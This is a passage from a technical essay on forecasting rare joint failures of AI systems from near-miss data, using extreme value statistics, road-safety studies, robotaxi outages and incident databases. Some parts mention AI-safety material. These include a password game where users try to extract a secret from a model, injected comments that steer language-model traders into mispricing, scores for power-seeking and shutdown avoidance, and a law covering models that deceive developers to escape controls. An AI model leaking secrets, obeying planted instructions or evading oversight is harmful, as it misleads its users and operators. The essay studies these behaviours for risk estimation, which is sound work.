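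Adding a fixed safety margin would not solve this, because the direction of the error also varies. In another analysis of WildChat prompts, the researchers used a similar offensive-word score and always forecast for a deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. They suspect that the score has a ceiling and the forecast line overshoots it, but their checks were inconclusive.

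The test and the deployment may also draw on different inputs. Suppose two in every billion deployment queries are of a type that the test source lacks. Common measures of the difference between the two sources would be almost zero, yet this type would probably set the worst score in a billion queries. Overall similarity between test data and real use is therefore weak evidence about the tail. A limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment would help more. If no high score is more than ten times as common there as in the test source, the operator can allow for the shift by forecasting for a deployment ten times as large, though the usual errors remain.

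### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the formula, because a better formula cannot predict scores that the test inputs carry no information about. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure its error on the highest scores in the simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

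They tested this in the gridworld and in a password game, where the model has to keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. On new tasks, the method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 in the gridworld and about 60 in the password game, so the typical error fell by a factor of roughly four to eight. Ordinary training to reduce the risk cut the squared error by less than a factor of six in the password game. In the gridworld, ordinary training did as well as the new method until both forecasts received a further statistical correction, which raised the factor to 26 for ordinary training and 52 for the new method.

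A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the password game without safeguards, the forecast error fell almost ninefold while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise an individual score. With that restriction, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

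In the first runs on toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks because the penalty for changing the model applied at the wrong point in its output. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence. A gentler version kept 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal, cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

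The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the main tasks were artificial. The method also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so it is mostly useful to a developer who must later make many forecasts from small tests.

A model trained against a score might also lower the score while the harm continues in a form that the score misses. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, which is a word or part of one. In an audit of 8,064 longer replies, an untrained model leaked the password 388 times, and 170 of those leaks came after the first token, outside the part that the score covers. The trained model leaked it in none, which is reassuring in this case.

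This training is also insufficient for estimating joint failures because it uses one score at a time. It could make the triage and dispatch forecasts more accurate without showing how often both scores are high together.

### Near misses and crashes on the road

Time to collision, a score used by road engineers, is easier to defend than a severity score for AI failures. It is the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed, so zero means a crash. Engineers fit extreme value models to short times and extrapolate to zero to estimate how often crashes happen, then compare the estimate with crash records.

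In *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues studied 100 drivers overtaking on two-lane roads in a simulator. At the end of each manoeuvre, they measured the time to collision with the oncoming car and the time gap to the car just passed. The drivers completed 1,287 manoeuvres and had nine head-on and two rear-end collisions. The researchers left these collisions out when fitting their models. Of the manoeuvres that ended with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, 1.9 percent were head-on collisions, and models of time to collision alone estimated 2.0 percent.

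They then modelled both scores together for manoeuvres in which both gaps were short. Their estimates of the chance of a collision ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 percent, compared with an observed rate of 1.9 percent. The observed rate is based on at most five collisions and has a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 3.6 percent, so a much worse model could have passed the same test.

Other two-variable studies report similar agreement. *Validating the bivariate extreme value modeling approach for road safety estimation* studied four intersections in two Canadian cities and found that most estimates fell within the 95 percent interval of the observed crashes. *Bivariate extreme value modeling for road safety estimation* found that, for merging traffic on a highway in Ottawa, two scores gave estimates much closer to the observed crashes than one score did. *A Bivariate Bayesian Hierarchical Extreme Value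 Model for Traffic Conflict-based Crash Estimation* found that using two scores instead of one improved accuracy only slightly at four intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that a two-variable model of threshold exceedances predicted crashes better overall than a two-variable model of block maxima, the worst value in each period.

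These results support extrapolation from near misses, but many of them provide little evidence about joint failures. The estimate in Cavadas and colleagues' study is for at least one of the two collisions, not for both together, and the chance of at least one event depends little on how the two are related. In the running example, at least one score passes its 1-in-2,000 level on 73 service-days a year if the scores are independent and on 36.5 if they are completely dependent, a factor of two. The number of service-days on which both do so ranges from 0.018 to 36.5, a factor of 2,000. A model could therefore be badly wrong about the dependence and still predict well how often at least one score passes its level.

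*Bivariate Bayesian hierarchical extreme value modeling* comes closer to the problem of two harms because it models rear-end and lane-changing conflicts together, on 14 curved stretches of a Chinese freeway. It argues that modeling each type of crash separately biases the estimates.

*How many are enough?* (Arun, Haque and colleagues, 2022), a study of three intersections in Brisbane, comes closest to testing a joint rate. It extracted 12,471 rear-end conflicts from video and scored each on the braking needed to avoid a crash and the change in speed a crash would cause, which is a guide to how badly people would be hurt. A severe crash was one where the braking needed was more than the car could manage and the speed change was above 16 metres per second. The model estimated 0.404 severe crashes a year, and the police-style crash records for 2015 to 2019 gave 0.4.

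Those Queensland government records contain only two severe crashes in the five years, so the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 0.05 to 1.4 a year.

Agreement to within 1 percent is too close to be evidence of accuracy. A count of two typically varies by about 70 percent either way by chance, so even a perfect model would usually miss it by more than 1 percent. Yet all seven combinations of scores that Arun and colleagues report gave estimates between 0.40 and 0.48 severe crashes a year, probably because the team chose the final thresholds partly by looking at the estimated crash frequencies. The combination with the closest estimate, 0.401, had an interval from 0 to 22 crashes a year, and it underestimated milder crashes by 41 percent.

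The study's model also leaves out the case that matters most for two services sharing an AI model, which is positively associated scores with η between 1/2 and 1. It joins the scores with a Gumbel copula, a description of dependence that allows only exact independence or asymptotic dependence. For braking and speed change, the fitted dependence was close to zero, with a limiting conditional chance below 3 percent. The study therefore offers some support for extrapolating nearly independent scores, but almost none for strongly associated ones.

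### Two scores for one AI system

Jones et al. and Schwarzer and Niekum forecast one score at a time, but their kind of score extends easily to a pair. Suppose the operator of the triage and dispatch model has 10,000 past emergency reports and can run the model on each one for both tasks.

1. Specify one severe behaviour for each task. For triage, it could be rating a patient who needs immediate care as able to wait. For dispatch, it could be sending the ambulance to the wrong address.
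2. Draw the reports at random from real use, and give the model the same report for both tasks.
3. Calculate both elicitation probabilities for every report. If the model chooses from fixed categories, it assigns each category a probability that the operator can read directly. Otherwise the operator has to sample outputs, and with 500 samples most probabilities far below 1 in 500 will come out as zero and tie.
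4. Rank the reports by each score and estimate η with the Hill estimator, as for service-days.
5. Fit a line to the highest values of each ψ to find how rare a severe value is.

The fourth step uses only ranks, so it does not need the straight-line assumption, but the fifth step does because an elicitation probability of 50 percent is a value of the score rather than a level.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that both scores pass their 5 percent levels on 80 reports and η is 0.75. Suppose also that each line forecasts an elicitation probability above 50 percent on 1 report in 100,000. Passing this severe level is then 5,000 times rarer than passing the 5 percent level. Dividing the joint rate at the 5 percent level, 0.008, by 5,000^(1/0.75) gives about 1 report in 11 million on which both failures are more likely than not. The 95 percent interval for η, 0.59 to 0.91, gives a range from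 1 in 230 million to 1 in 1.4 million. This range doesn't include errors in the two lines. If severe values of each score were six times as common as forecast, about the average error Jones and colleagues found for such frequencies, the joint rate would be 11 times as high.

This result counts dangerous reports, not joint harms. If the model produces its two outputs independently for a given report, the chance of both harms is the product of the two elicitation probabilities, and the joint rate is the average of that product over all reports. For example, suppose 1 report in 1,000 is confusing enough to give each failure a probability of 50 percent, and each failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on all other reports. Each failure then occurs on about 6 reports in 10,000. Both occur together on about 1 report in 4,000, whereas multiplying the two overall rates would give about 1 in 2.8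 million.

The average can also include many reports with modest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one bad output can be high even when no single query is very likely to elicit one. An operator should therefore calculate the average product as well as the tail estimate. If one output feeds into the other, the product is wrong too, so the operator has to run both tasks together and count how often both fail.

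The report scores also need to be combined by service-day, because a joint failure on one day may involve two different patients. For each past day, the operator can combine the triage probabilities of all its reports into the chance of at least one severe triage failure, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, and do the same for dispatch. The η for these pairs of daily scores may differ from the η across reports, since a busy day raises both scores even if no single report is hard for both tasks. Replaying old reports still misses cascades, because the replay does not change which ambulances are free.

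Published experiments nearly provide such pairs. In Jones and colleagues' study, a system prompt can have one score for seeking power and another for avoiding shutdown, and ranking the prompts on each score would give an estimate of η. Schwarzer and Niekum scored the same 602,365 WildChat prompts by reply length and toxicity, but analysed each score separately. Length is hardly a harm, so that pair would test the method rather than estimate risk.

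### When near misses and disasters have different causes

The premise clearly fails in the gridworld. The risk score there is regret, the amount by which the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one. The worst scores in deployment come from traps, but high scores on layouts without traps come from poor routes, which give no information about how the agent handles traps.

Suppose that nearly all the near misses in the triage service come from crowding. When many patients wait at once, the model puts similar cases in slightly the wrong order, and the severity score rises smoothly with the length of the queue. The disasters happen when a laboratory changes the unit in which it reports a blood test, and the model reads dangerous results as normal. If this happens on 1 service-day in 50,000, a record of 10,000 service-days has an 82 percent chance of containing no example,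 but the expanded service would have an average of one or two a year.

The operator's plots could look excellent in this situation. The crowded days might follow a straight line, the estimate of η might be stable, and more data of the same kind would narrow every interval. Hiring more staff would then reduce crowding and lower the scores, so the forecast would fall while the laboratory failures continued at the same rate. (If the wrong readings also misled dispatch, they would be a common cause of joint failures.)

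Reviewing the causes of the highest scores gives some protection. If crowding explains nearly all days beyond the 5 percent level but only half of those beyond the 1 percent level, another mechanism is becoming more important at higher scores and the extrapolation is suspect. Another warning is a forecast that changes when the line is fitted to more scores, though Schwarzer and Niekum note that either ordinary curvature or a mixture of causes can produce this change. Neither check can detect a cause that is absent from the record.

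The operator can test the score more directly for causes it already knows about. It can take severe failures from other services, recreate milder versions of the same inputs, and see whether the score rises before the harm occurs. The score might fail this check when a blood test result is in the wrong unit, because the model could be fully confident in its reading until the error was large enough to kill someone.

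## Common causes that moderate data do not show

Even if both severity scores track their harms perfectly, a forecast can fail because the extrapolation also assumes that the power law seen at intermediate levels continues at extreme ones. A common cause, which is a single event or defect that causes several harms or system failures at once, can make this assumption false without leaving a trace in the record.

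### A defect that occurs once in 33,000 service-days

Suppose a defect in the model behind triage and dispatch makes it misread nearly every report when a region's records system sends messages in an outdated format. The model then rates urgent patients as stable and sends ambulances to old addresses. This happens with probability 0.00003 per service-day and pushes both scores far above their values on any other day. On all other days, the scores follow the power law with η = 0.75, as before.

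The chance that 10,000 service-days contain no such event is (1 − 0.00003)^10,000, or 74 percent. In that case, the operator would count about 80 joint exceedances at the 5 percent level, estimate η at about 0.75, and see nothing odd in the plots. At the 1-in-20,000 level, exceedances of each threshold are 1,000 times rarer. Since 1,000^(1/0.75) is 10,000, the extrapolated joint rate is 0.008/10,000, or 0.0000008. The defect adds 0.00003, so the true rate is about 38 times the estimate.

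| Level | Conditional chance, extrapolated | Conditional chance, true | Joint exceedances a year, extrapolated | Joint exceedances a year, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 16% | 584 | 586 |
| 1% | 9.4% | 9.6% | 68 | 70 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.4% | 9.2% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.6% | 60% | 0.06 | 2.2 |

The defect contributes the same 0.00003 at every level in the table, while ordinary joint exceedances become rarer in proportion to p^(4/3). The defect accounts for about one joint exceedance in 270 at the 5 percent level and 99 percent of them at the 1-in-20,000 level. The true conditional chance therefore falls at first, reaches a minimum of about 7 percent near the 1-in-600 level, and then rises. A record of 10,000 days should contain only about one joint exceedance at the 1-in-600 level, so the operator has almost no data beyond the point where the chance starts to rise.

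Behavior at levels rarer than 0.00003, where only the worst defect days remain, determines whether this pair is asymptotically dependent in the strict sense. If the worst of those days for triage are not also the worst for dispatch, the conditional chance of a second failure eventually falls to zero. That limit is of little use to the operator, who faces a 60 percent chance of a second failure at the 1-in-20,000 level.

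The forecast is still too low after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for η gives 0.31 joint failures a year at this level, about a seventh of the true number. Assuming asymptotic dependence, with η = 1, gives 0.58 a year, about a quarter of the true number, because it holds the conditional chance at the 16 percent seen in moderate data instead of letting it fall.

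In the other 26 percent of cases, the record contains at least one defect day. One such day would raise the estimate of η to about 0.82, a change well within sampling error, and the extrapolated rate would still be too low by a factor of about 17. The operator would learn far more from investigating that day than from the revised estimate.

### Difficult inputs and coincident failures

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams each write a program to the same specification, then using the majority output. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both fail on only one in a million.

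Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this calculation is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input raises every program's chance of failure. Littlewood and Miller generalised the argument in 1989 to systems built by different methods. Let f(x) be the chance that one system fails on input x, and g(x) the chance that the other does. If the systems fail independently once the input is fixed, the chance that both fail is f(x) × g(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

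P(both fail) = average of f × average of g + covariance of f and g

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both systems. If f and g are equal, as in Eckhardt and Lee's case, the covariance is the variance of f, which is zero only when every input is equally hard.

In the earlier example of confusing emergency reports, the covariance makes up more than 99 percent of the joint rate, and nearly all of the covariance comes from the one report in 1,000 that confuses the model. A test can easily miss such inputs, as with the rare maze layouts described earlier.

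The same formula applies at each severity level. In the defect example, 0.00003 of the covariance stays constant as the thresholds rise, but the extrapolation rule in effect assumes that all of it shrinks as a power of p.

The systems don't always fail independently once the input is fixed. Cascades are one exception. Another is two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, unless each input makes failure either certain or impossible. Two such copies fail together exactly as often as a single copy fails, so the second adds no protection.

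In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran all of them on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than independence would predict. The numbers apply only to small programs by students, but there is little reason to expect more independence from AI models trained on overlapping data.

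### Sixty-seven language models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers fail together. One of the tests was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of those (5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent).

Chen then fitted a Gaussian copula to how often each pair of models was wrong together. This copula gives the models' errors the same kind of dependence as jointly normal scores. It predicted that all 67 models would be wrong together on 2.3 percent of problems, less than half the observed rate. Chen had to adjust the fitted correlations to make them mutually consistent, which lowered them and probably widened the gap. But a different copula, which allows asymptotic dependence, did little better, predicting 2.6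 percent.

The shortfall grew with the number of models. In a simpler version of the Gaussian model, two models showed no shortfall, because the fit reproduces pairs by construction. For all 67 models, the shortfall reached a factor of about 2.5. Chen attributes it to a common-mode component, a set of questions on which every model fails at once. The defect in the running example has the same kind of structure.

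Data on pairs cannot determine how often three or more systems fail together, however many pairs there are. Chen proves this with an example of three models. The table gives the probability of each number of wrong answers in two versions of the example, with independent models for comparison:

| Models wrong | Never all three | Sometimes all three | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
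| 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In all three columns, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the chance that all three models are wrong together is zero, a quarter or an eighth, depending on the column.

This problem does not arise with only two harms, because the operator's record of pairs is the record of joint failures. It would arise if the operator added a third service or wanted to know how often many regions fail on the same day. Chen's result therefore tests a different extrapolation, from pairs to a large group at one fixed level of severity. It supports the general worry about common causes but does not show how joint rates change as failures become more severe.

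### Wrong answers or wrong answer keys

Seventeen problems are few enough for grading errors to matter. A faulty answer key, or a grading program that rejects a correct answer because of its format, marks every model wrong at once, which looks exactly like a common cause in the data.

The best single model scored only 83.6 percent, which is one reason for suspicion. DeepSeek reported 97.3 percent on MATH-500 for its R1 model in January 2025, and Chen's group included much newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Chen excluded variants built purely for long reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, but overly strict grading could also contribute.

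Errors of this kind are common. *ASyMOB* (2025) puts labelling and formatting errors at up to 5 to 10 percent in existing mathematics benchmarks, and 5 percent of 330 problems would be 16 or 17. One of its examples is a stray comma in a stored answer, which stops automatic graders from recognising correct replies. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one, the question asks how many balloons a boy brought to a park, and the answer key also counts those he bought after arriving. According to *UGMathBench* (2025), researchers are still releasing improved grading code for MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. None of this establishes the error rate in MATH-500 itself, but about ten bad problems would bring the observed rate down to the prediction. (The prediction would also fall somewhat, because the same problems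 inflate the pairwise figures.)

Chen corrected one grading fault that had put a model's accuracy off by 26 percentage points, but does not report checking the MATH-500 answer key. The evidence from programming problems is better in this respect because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models tested still failed the same 5 of those 63 problems, which is 1.7 times the rate predicted by the full Gaussian copula. Common causes beyond those captured by the copula therefore seem likely, but five events are too few to estimate their effect well.

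Wrong answers are also not harms, since failing a hard programming problem injures nobody. The problems that every model fails are often just the hardest ones, and these joint failures are common enough to count directly.

### A common shock across a fleet

In finance, diversification works because independent losses partly cancel in a large portfolio. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that diversification stops working for a fleet of AI agents exposed to a common shock, such as a bad update to the model they share. They model each agent's harm in an episode as the sum of a private part, independent of the other agents, and a shock common to the whole fleet.

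In their numerical example, the average private harm is 0.15, and a shock that adds 1 to each agent's harm occurs in 3 percent of episodes. The expected harm per agent is 0.18. In a very large fleet, the private parts average out, so the average harm is 0.15 in episodes without a shock and 1.15 in episodes with one. The shock episodes make up three-fifths of the worst 5 percent, so the average harm over that 5 percent is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. Adding more agents cannot bring this average below 0.75. Without the shock, it would approach 0.15 as the fleet grew.

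Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters for illustration. The theorem assumes that a common shock exists and derives the consequences, so it provides no evidence of how often one occurs. They acknowledge that a fleet's whole history may contain "zero or one fleet-wide events", which makes the most important parameter the hardest to estimate.

One of their applications is a fleet of triage assistants that share a clinical model. An update that worsens the model's decisions harms patients of every assistant at the same time, so adding assistants does not make the worst days less severe.

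A fleet-wide shock also makes the operator's record much less informative. The 74 percent calculated earlier assumes that outdated messages reach each region separately. If one event instead triggered the defect in every region at once, each calendar day would provide only one chance to observe it. Ten thousand service-days collected in 50 regions cover only 200 calendar days. With a probability of 0.00003 per day, the chance of seeing no such event in that time is 99.4 percent. The full service would still average about two regional failures a year, but they would come as 200 failures on a single day about once in 91 years.

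### Language-model traders in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied whether language models that trade an asset make the same mistakes. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Having the same provider made no significant difference. The analysis has only 21 pairs of models, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would give.

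The researchers then placed copies of one model at a time in a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. As the copies replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. Someone who saw only these ordinary conditions would have concluded that adding agents made the market safer.

In another condition, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, with instructions to trade on a lower estimate. When language models made all the trades, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

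This is a clear case of good behaviour in ordinary conditions that reverses under a rare shared input. But the comments told every agent to make the same error, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers designed them. The market had a single asset, with three runs per setting. Each run used only one kind of language model, so the experiment did not test whether a market with many different models would fail in the same way.

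### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed responses. The company said its approach had been "effective during smaller outages".

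SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo taxis were in the outage area and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96 percent of cases, the taxi eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it.

The blackout also increased the need for clear roads. Emergency operators received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and stalled taxis obstructed some of the responding vehicles. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a taxi blocked its way. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

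A queue can explain why smaller outages gave so little warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote operators can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, hardly any taxi waits long. At 70 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after an hour 600 taxis are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to answer. Waiting times recorded below the limit would not show how fast they grow above it. This pattern fits the report in The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, that the taxis coped early in the blackout but overloaded the system as they met more dark signals towards evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

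The stalled taxis could then cause further stoppages. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, images show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and clearing them may require moving particular vehicles first. A system that handles each vehicle independently may have difficulty doing this.

The harm the taxis caused is harder to estimate. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes staff left many others unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency, but warns that the effects of the taxis are difficult to separate from those of the blackout.

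A second fleet failed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. A police officer said that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis were affected, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites an engineering professor who thought the cause was more likely a lost connection to the company's central system than a fault in the driving software. If the professor is right, neither failure began in the model that drives the cars, and more thorough testing of that model would probably not have revealed either one.

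### How far separation helps

Two services that share a model can still fail on different reports, and Littlewood and Miller's covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all reports are medically ambiguous and the other half have unclear addresses. Triage fails only on ambiguous reports, dispatch fails only on reports with unclear addresses, and each fails on 2 percent of those reports. Each service therefore fails on 1 percent of all reports. Independence would predict a joint failure on 1 report in 10,000, but the two services never fail on the same report.

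An imperfect safeguard on one service can also considerably reduce the effect of a common cause. Suppose a separate program checks every address against a map and prevents the dispatch failure on nine out of ten defect days. The true joint rate at the 1-in-20,000 level then falls from 38 times the extrapolated rate to about four times.

Releasing updates in stages limits how much of the service a bad update can reach. In another illustrative calculation by Nagaraj and Lee, about irreversible harm, the floor is 0.304 when the whole fleet is exposed to the shock, and their formula gives 0.157 when half of it is. An operator who tries an update in ten regions first will catch a defect that appears within days. But if the defect appears only when an outdated message arrives months later, all 200 regions will already be running the defective version.

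The case for using different models is more mixed. Chen compared 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that all of them got wrong. But a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 52 guessing models would almost never all be wrong. Chen later removed the options and gave the questions to 18 models. All 18 failed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, as graded by a panel of AI judges. The count ranged from 3 under the most lenient grading rule to 19 under the strictest.

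Changing providers may not help much either. On the harder of two tests in Chen's study, the average error correlation was 0.40 between models from the same provider and 0.38 between models from different ones. If the operator bought its dispatch model elsewhere, the new model might read the outdated messages correctly, but it would probably still misread many of the reports that the triage model misreads. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents running different models can develop a common risk if the agents imitate one another more under stress, although the study assumes this behaviour and does not observe it.

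A common cause can also make a safeguard fail. Waymo had people remotely confirm decisions that its driving software was unsure about, but the blackout overloaded this safeguard because so many taxis needed confirmation at once. An estimate should therefore credit the operator's map check only with the failures it prevents on defect days, however well it performs on other days. If the check takes its addresses from the same outdated messages, it will approve wrong addresses, and the true joint rate will again be about 38 times the extrapolated rate.

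## Scarce, changing and selected incident data

Extrapolation also requires the observations to come from one stable process that will continue. The running example has assumed this, since the operator has two scores for every service-day, good or bad, and the same model produced all of them. People outside the company have no such record and must rely on public incident reports. The operator's own record also becomes harder to use once the developer updates the model or hospitals stop using it after a bad day.

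### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database, an archive run by a non-profit organisation, had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to have a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, harm or a credible near harm, and at least one adequate source. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

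That rule makes sense for an archive of harms, but it leaves out many of the milder events that an extrapolation starts from. The entries also contain little information about severity. In an early set of 100 entries that the AI Incident Database classified, 41 involved actual harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

The number of new entries depends partly on where the editors look. Atherton (2026) counted 108 new incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 from May to July in a later roundup. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Some of the other entries describe events from years before. Our World in Data (2025) warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that counts for past years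 also keep changing.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects far more events automatically. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into actual harms (incidents), events that could plausibly lead to harm (hazards), and unrelated events. A hazard can be merely a warning. One December entry records Elon Musk saying that AI could lead to human extinction.

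The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The total fell from about 17,629, when the OECD's newest entries dated from 14 September, to about 17,048, when they dated from 16 September. The OECD is re-annotating entries from before November 2024 with its current method, which might explain the drop.

### Why these counts do not give a rate

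The number of reports is roughly the number of uses, times the chance of harm per use, times the chance that someone reports the harm. If reports double, any of the three could have doubled. Neither database records the number of uses, and the OECD says many incidents never become public. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn against using incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, avoids the problem by tracking each theme's share of media coverage, but that share measures media attention rather than the rate of harm.

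Stock returns have none of these gaps. A stock has a return on every trading day, whether or not anything went wrong, and two stocks have returns on the same days. Nolde and colleagues could use every day of paired returns, so their sample did not depend on what journalists had noticed.

Transport comes closer to this than most uses of AI. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* notes that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, a comparison that requires a count of miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crash counts, so anyone can calculate its crashes per million miles. But mileage is a poor unit for joint failures, because a rate per mile would spread one day's stoppages, such as those during the San Francisco blackout, over a whole year of driving.

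*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process when data on AI failures are missing. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, the analyst could start with the picking times of older machines. To represent failures peculiar to AI, the model has a small probability of drawing a time from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. The analyst then revises both distributions as data arrive.

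This is a reasonable way to start modeling one score. To estimate a joint rate, the analyst must also choose how the scores depend on each other, and that choice largely determines the estimate. The operator could borrow records of triage and dispatch errors from the years when people did both jobs. But those people did not share a model, so the records would not show how often a defect in a shared model misleads both services at once.

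### What reporting laws add

Some laws now require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computation) 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls also count, even if nobody is hurt. A hospital model's error in assessing an urgent patient would probably not count.

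The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers critical safety incidents and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act is more relevant to the running example. It already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A separate duty applies to high-risk systems, including those used for emergency patient triage and the dispatch of emergency services. Their providers would generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone dies. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission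 proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

These reports would record that an event passed a legal threshold and describe what happened, but they would not rate its severity on a continuous scale. They need not include how many times the system ran without an incident. A regulator could learn that two harms coincided if one report described both or someone matched two separate reports. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. That monitoring could produce the missing exposure data, but incident reports would not automatically include it.

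High reporting thresholds also limit the data. If η is 0.75, a regulator who receives reports only beyond the 1-in-2,000 level would see about one joint failure a year from the expanded triage and dispatch service, and none of the milder events needed to estimate η. Reports of near misses could fill that gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of "incident", but it found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what the term should cover.

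### Eight versions in one record

If the operator's 10,000 service-days are split evenly across eight versions of the model, each version has 1,250 service-days and about 10 joint exceedances at the 5 percent level. A count of 10 has a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 18. If one version had twice the joint rate of its predecessor, the usual test comparing the two counts would detect the change less than half the time.

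The problem is much worse for η. With 10 joint exceedances and a true η of 0.75, the Hill estimate has a standard error of 0.24. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.29 to the maximum of 1, so we cannot tell from a single version's data whether its two harms are positively associated.

Pooling all eight versions restores the 80 joint exceedances, but it can create an association that no version has. Suppose the two scores are independent within every version, and one faulty version has many more bad days than the others:

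| | Service-days | Each score passes its threshold | Days on which both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary versions | 8,750 | 2.2% | 4 |
| One faulty version | 1,250 | 24.6% | 76 |
| Whole record | 10,000 | 5% | 80 |

The last row is identical to the operator's record, even though within each version a bad triage day does not make bad dispatch more likely. If the developer has since replaced the faulty version, the pooled joint rate of 0.8 percent is about 17 times too high for the current version. If the faulty version is now in service, the pooled rate is too low by a factor of about 7.6.

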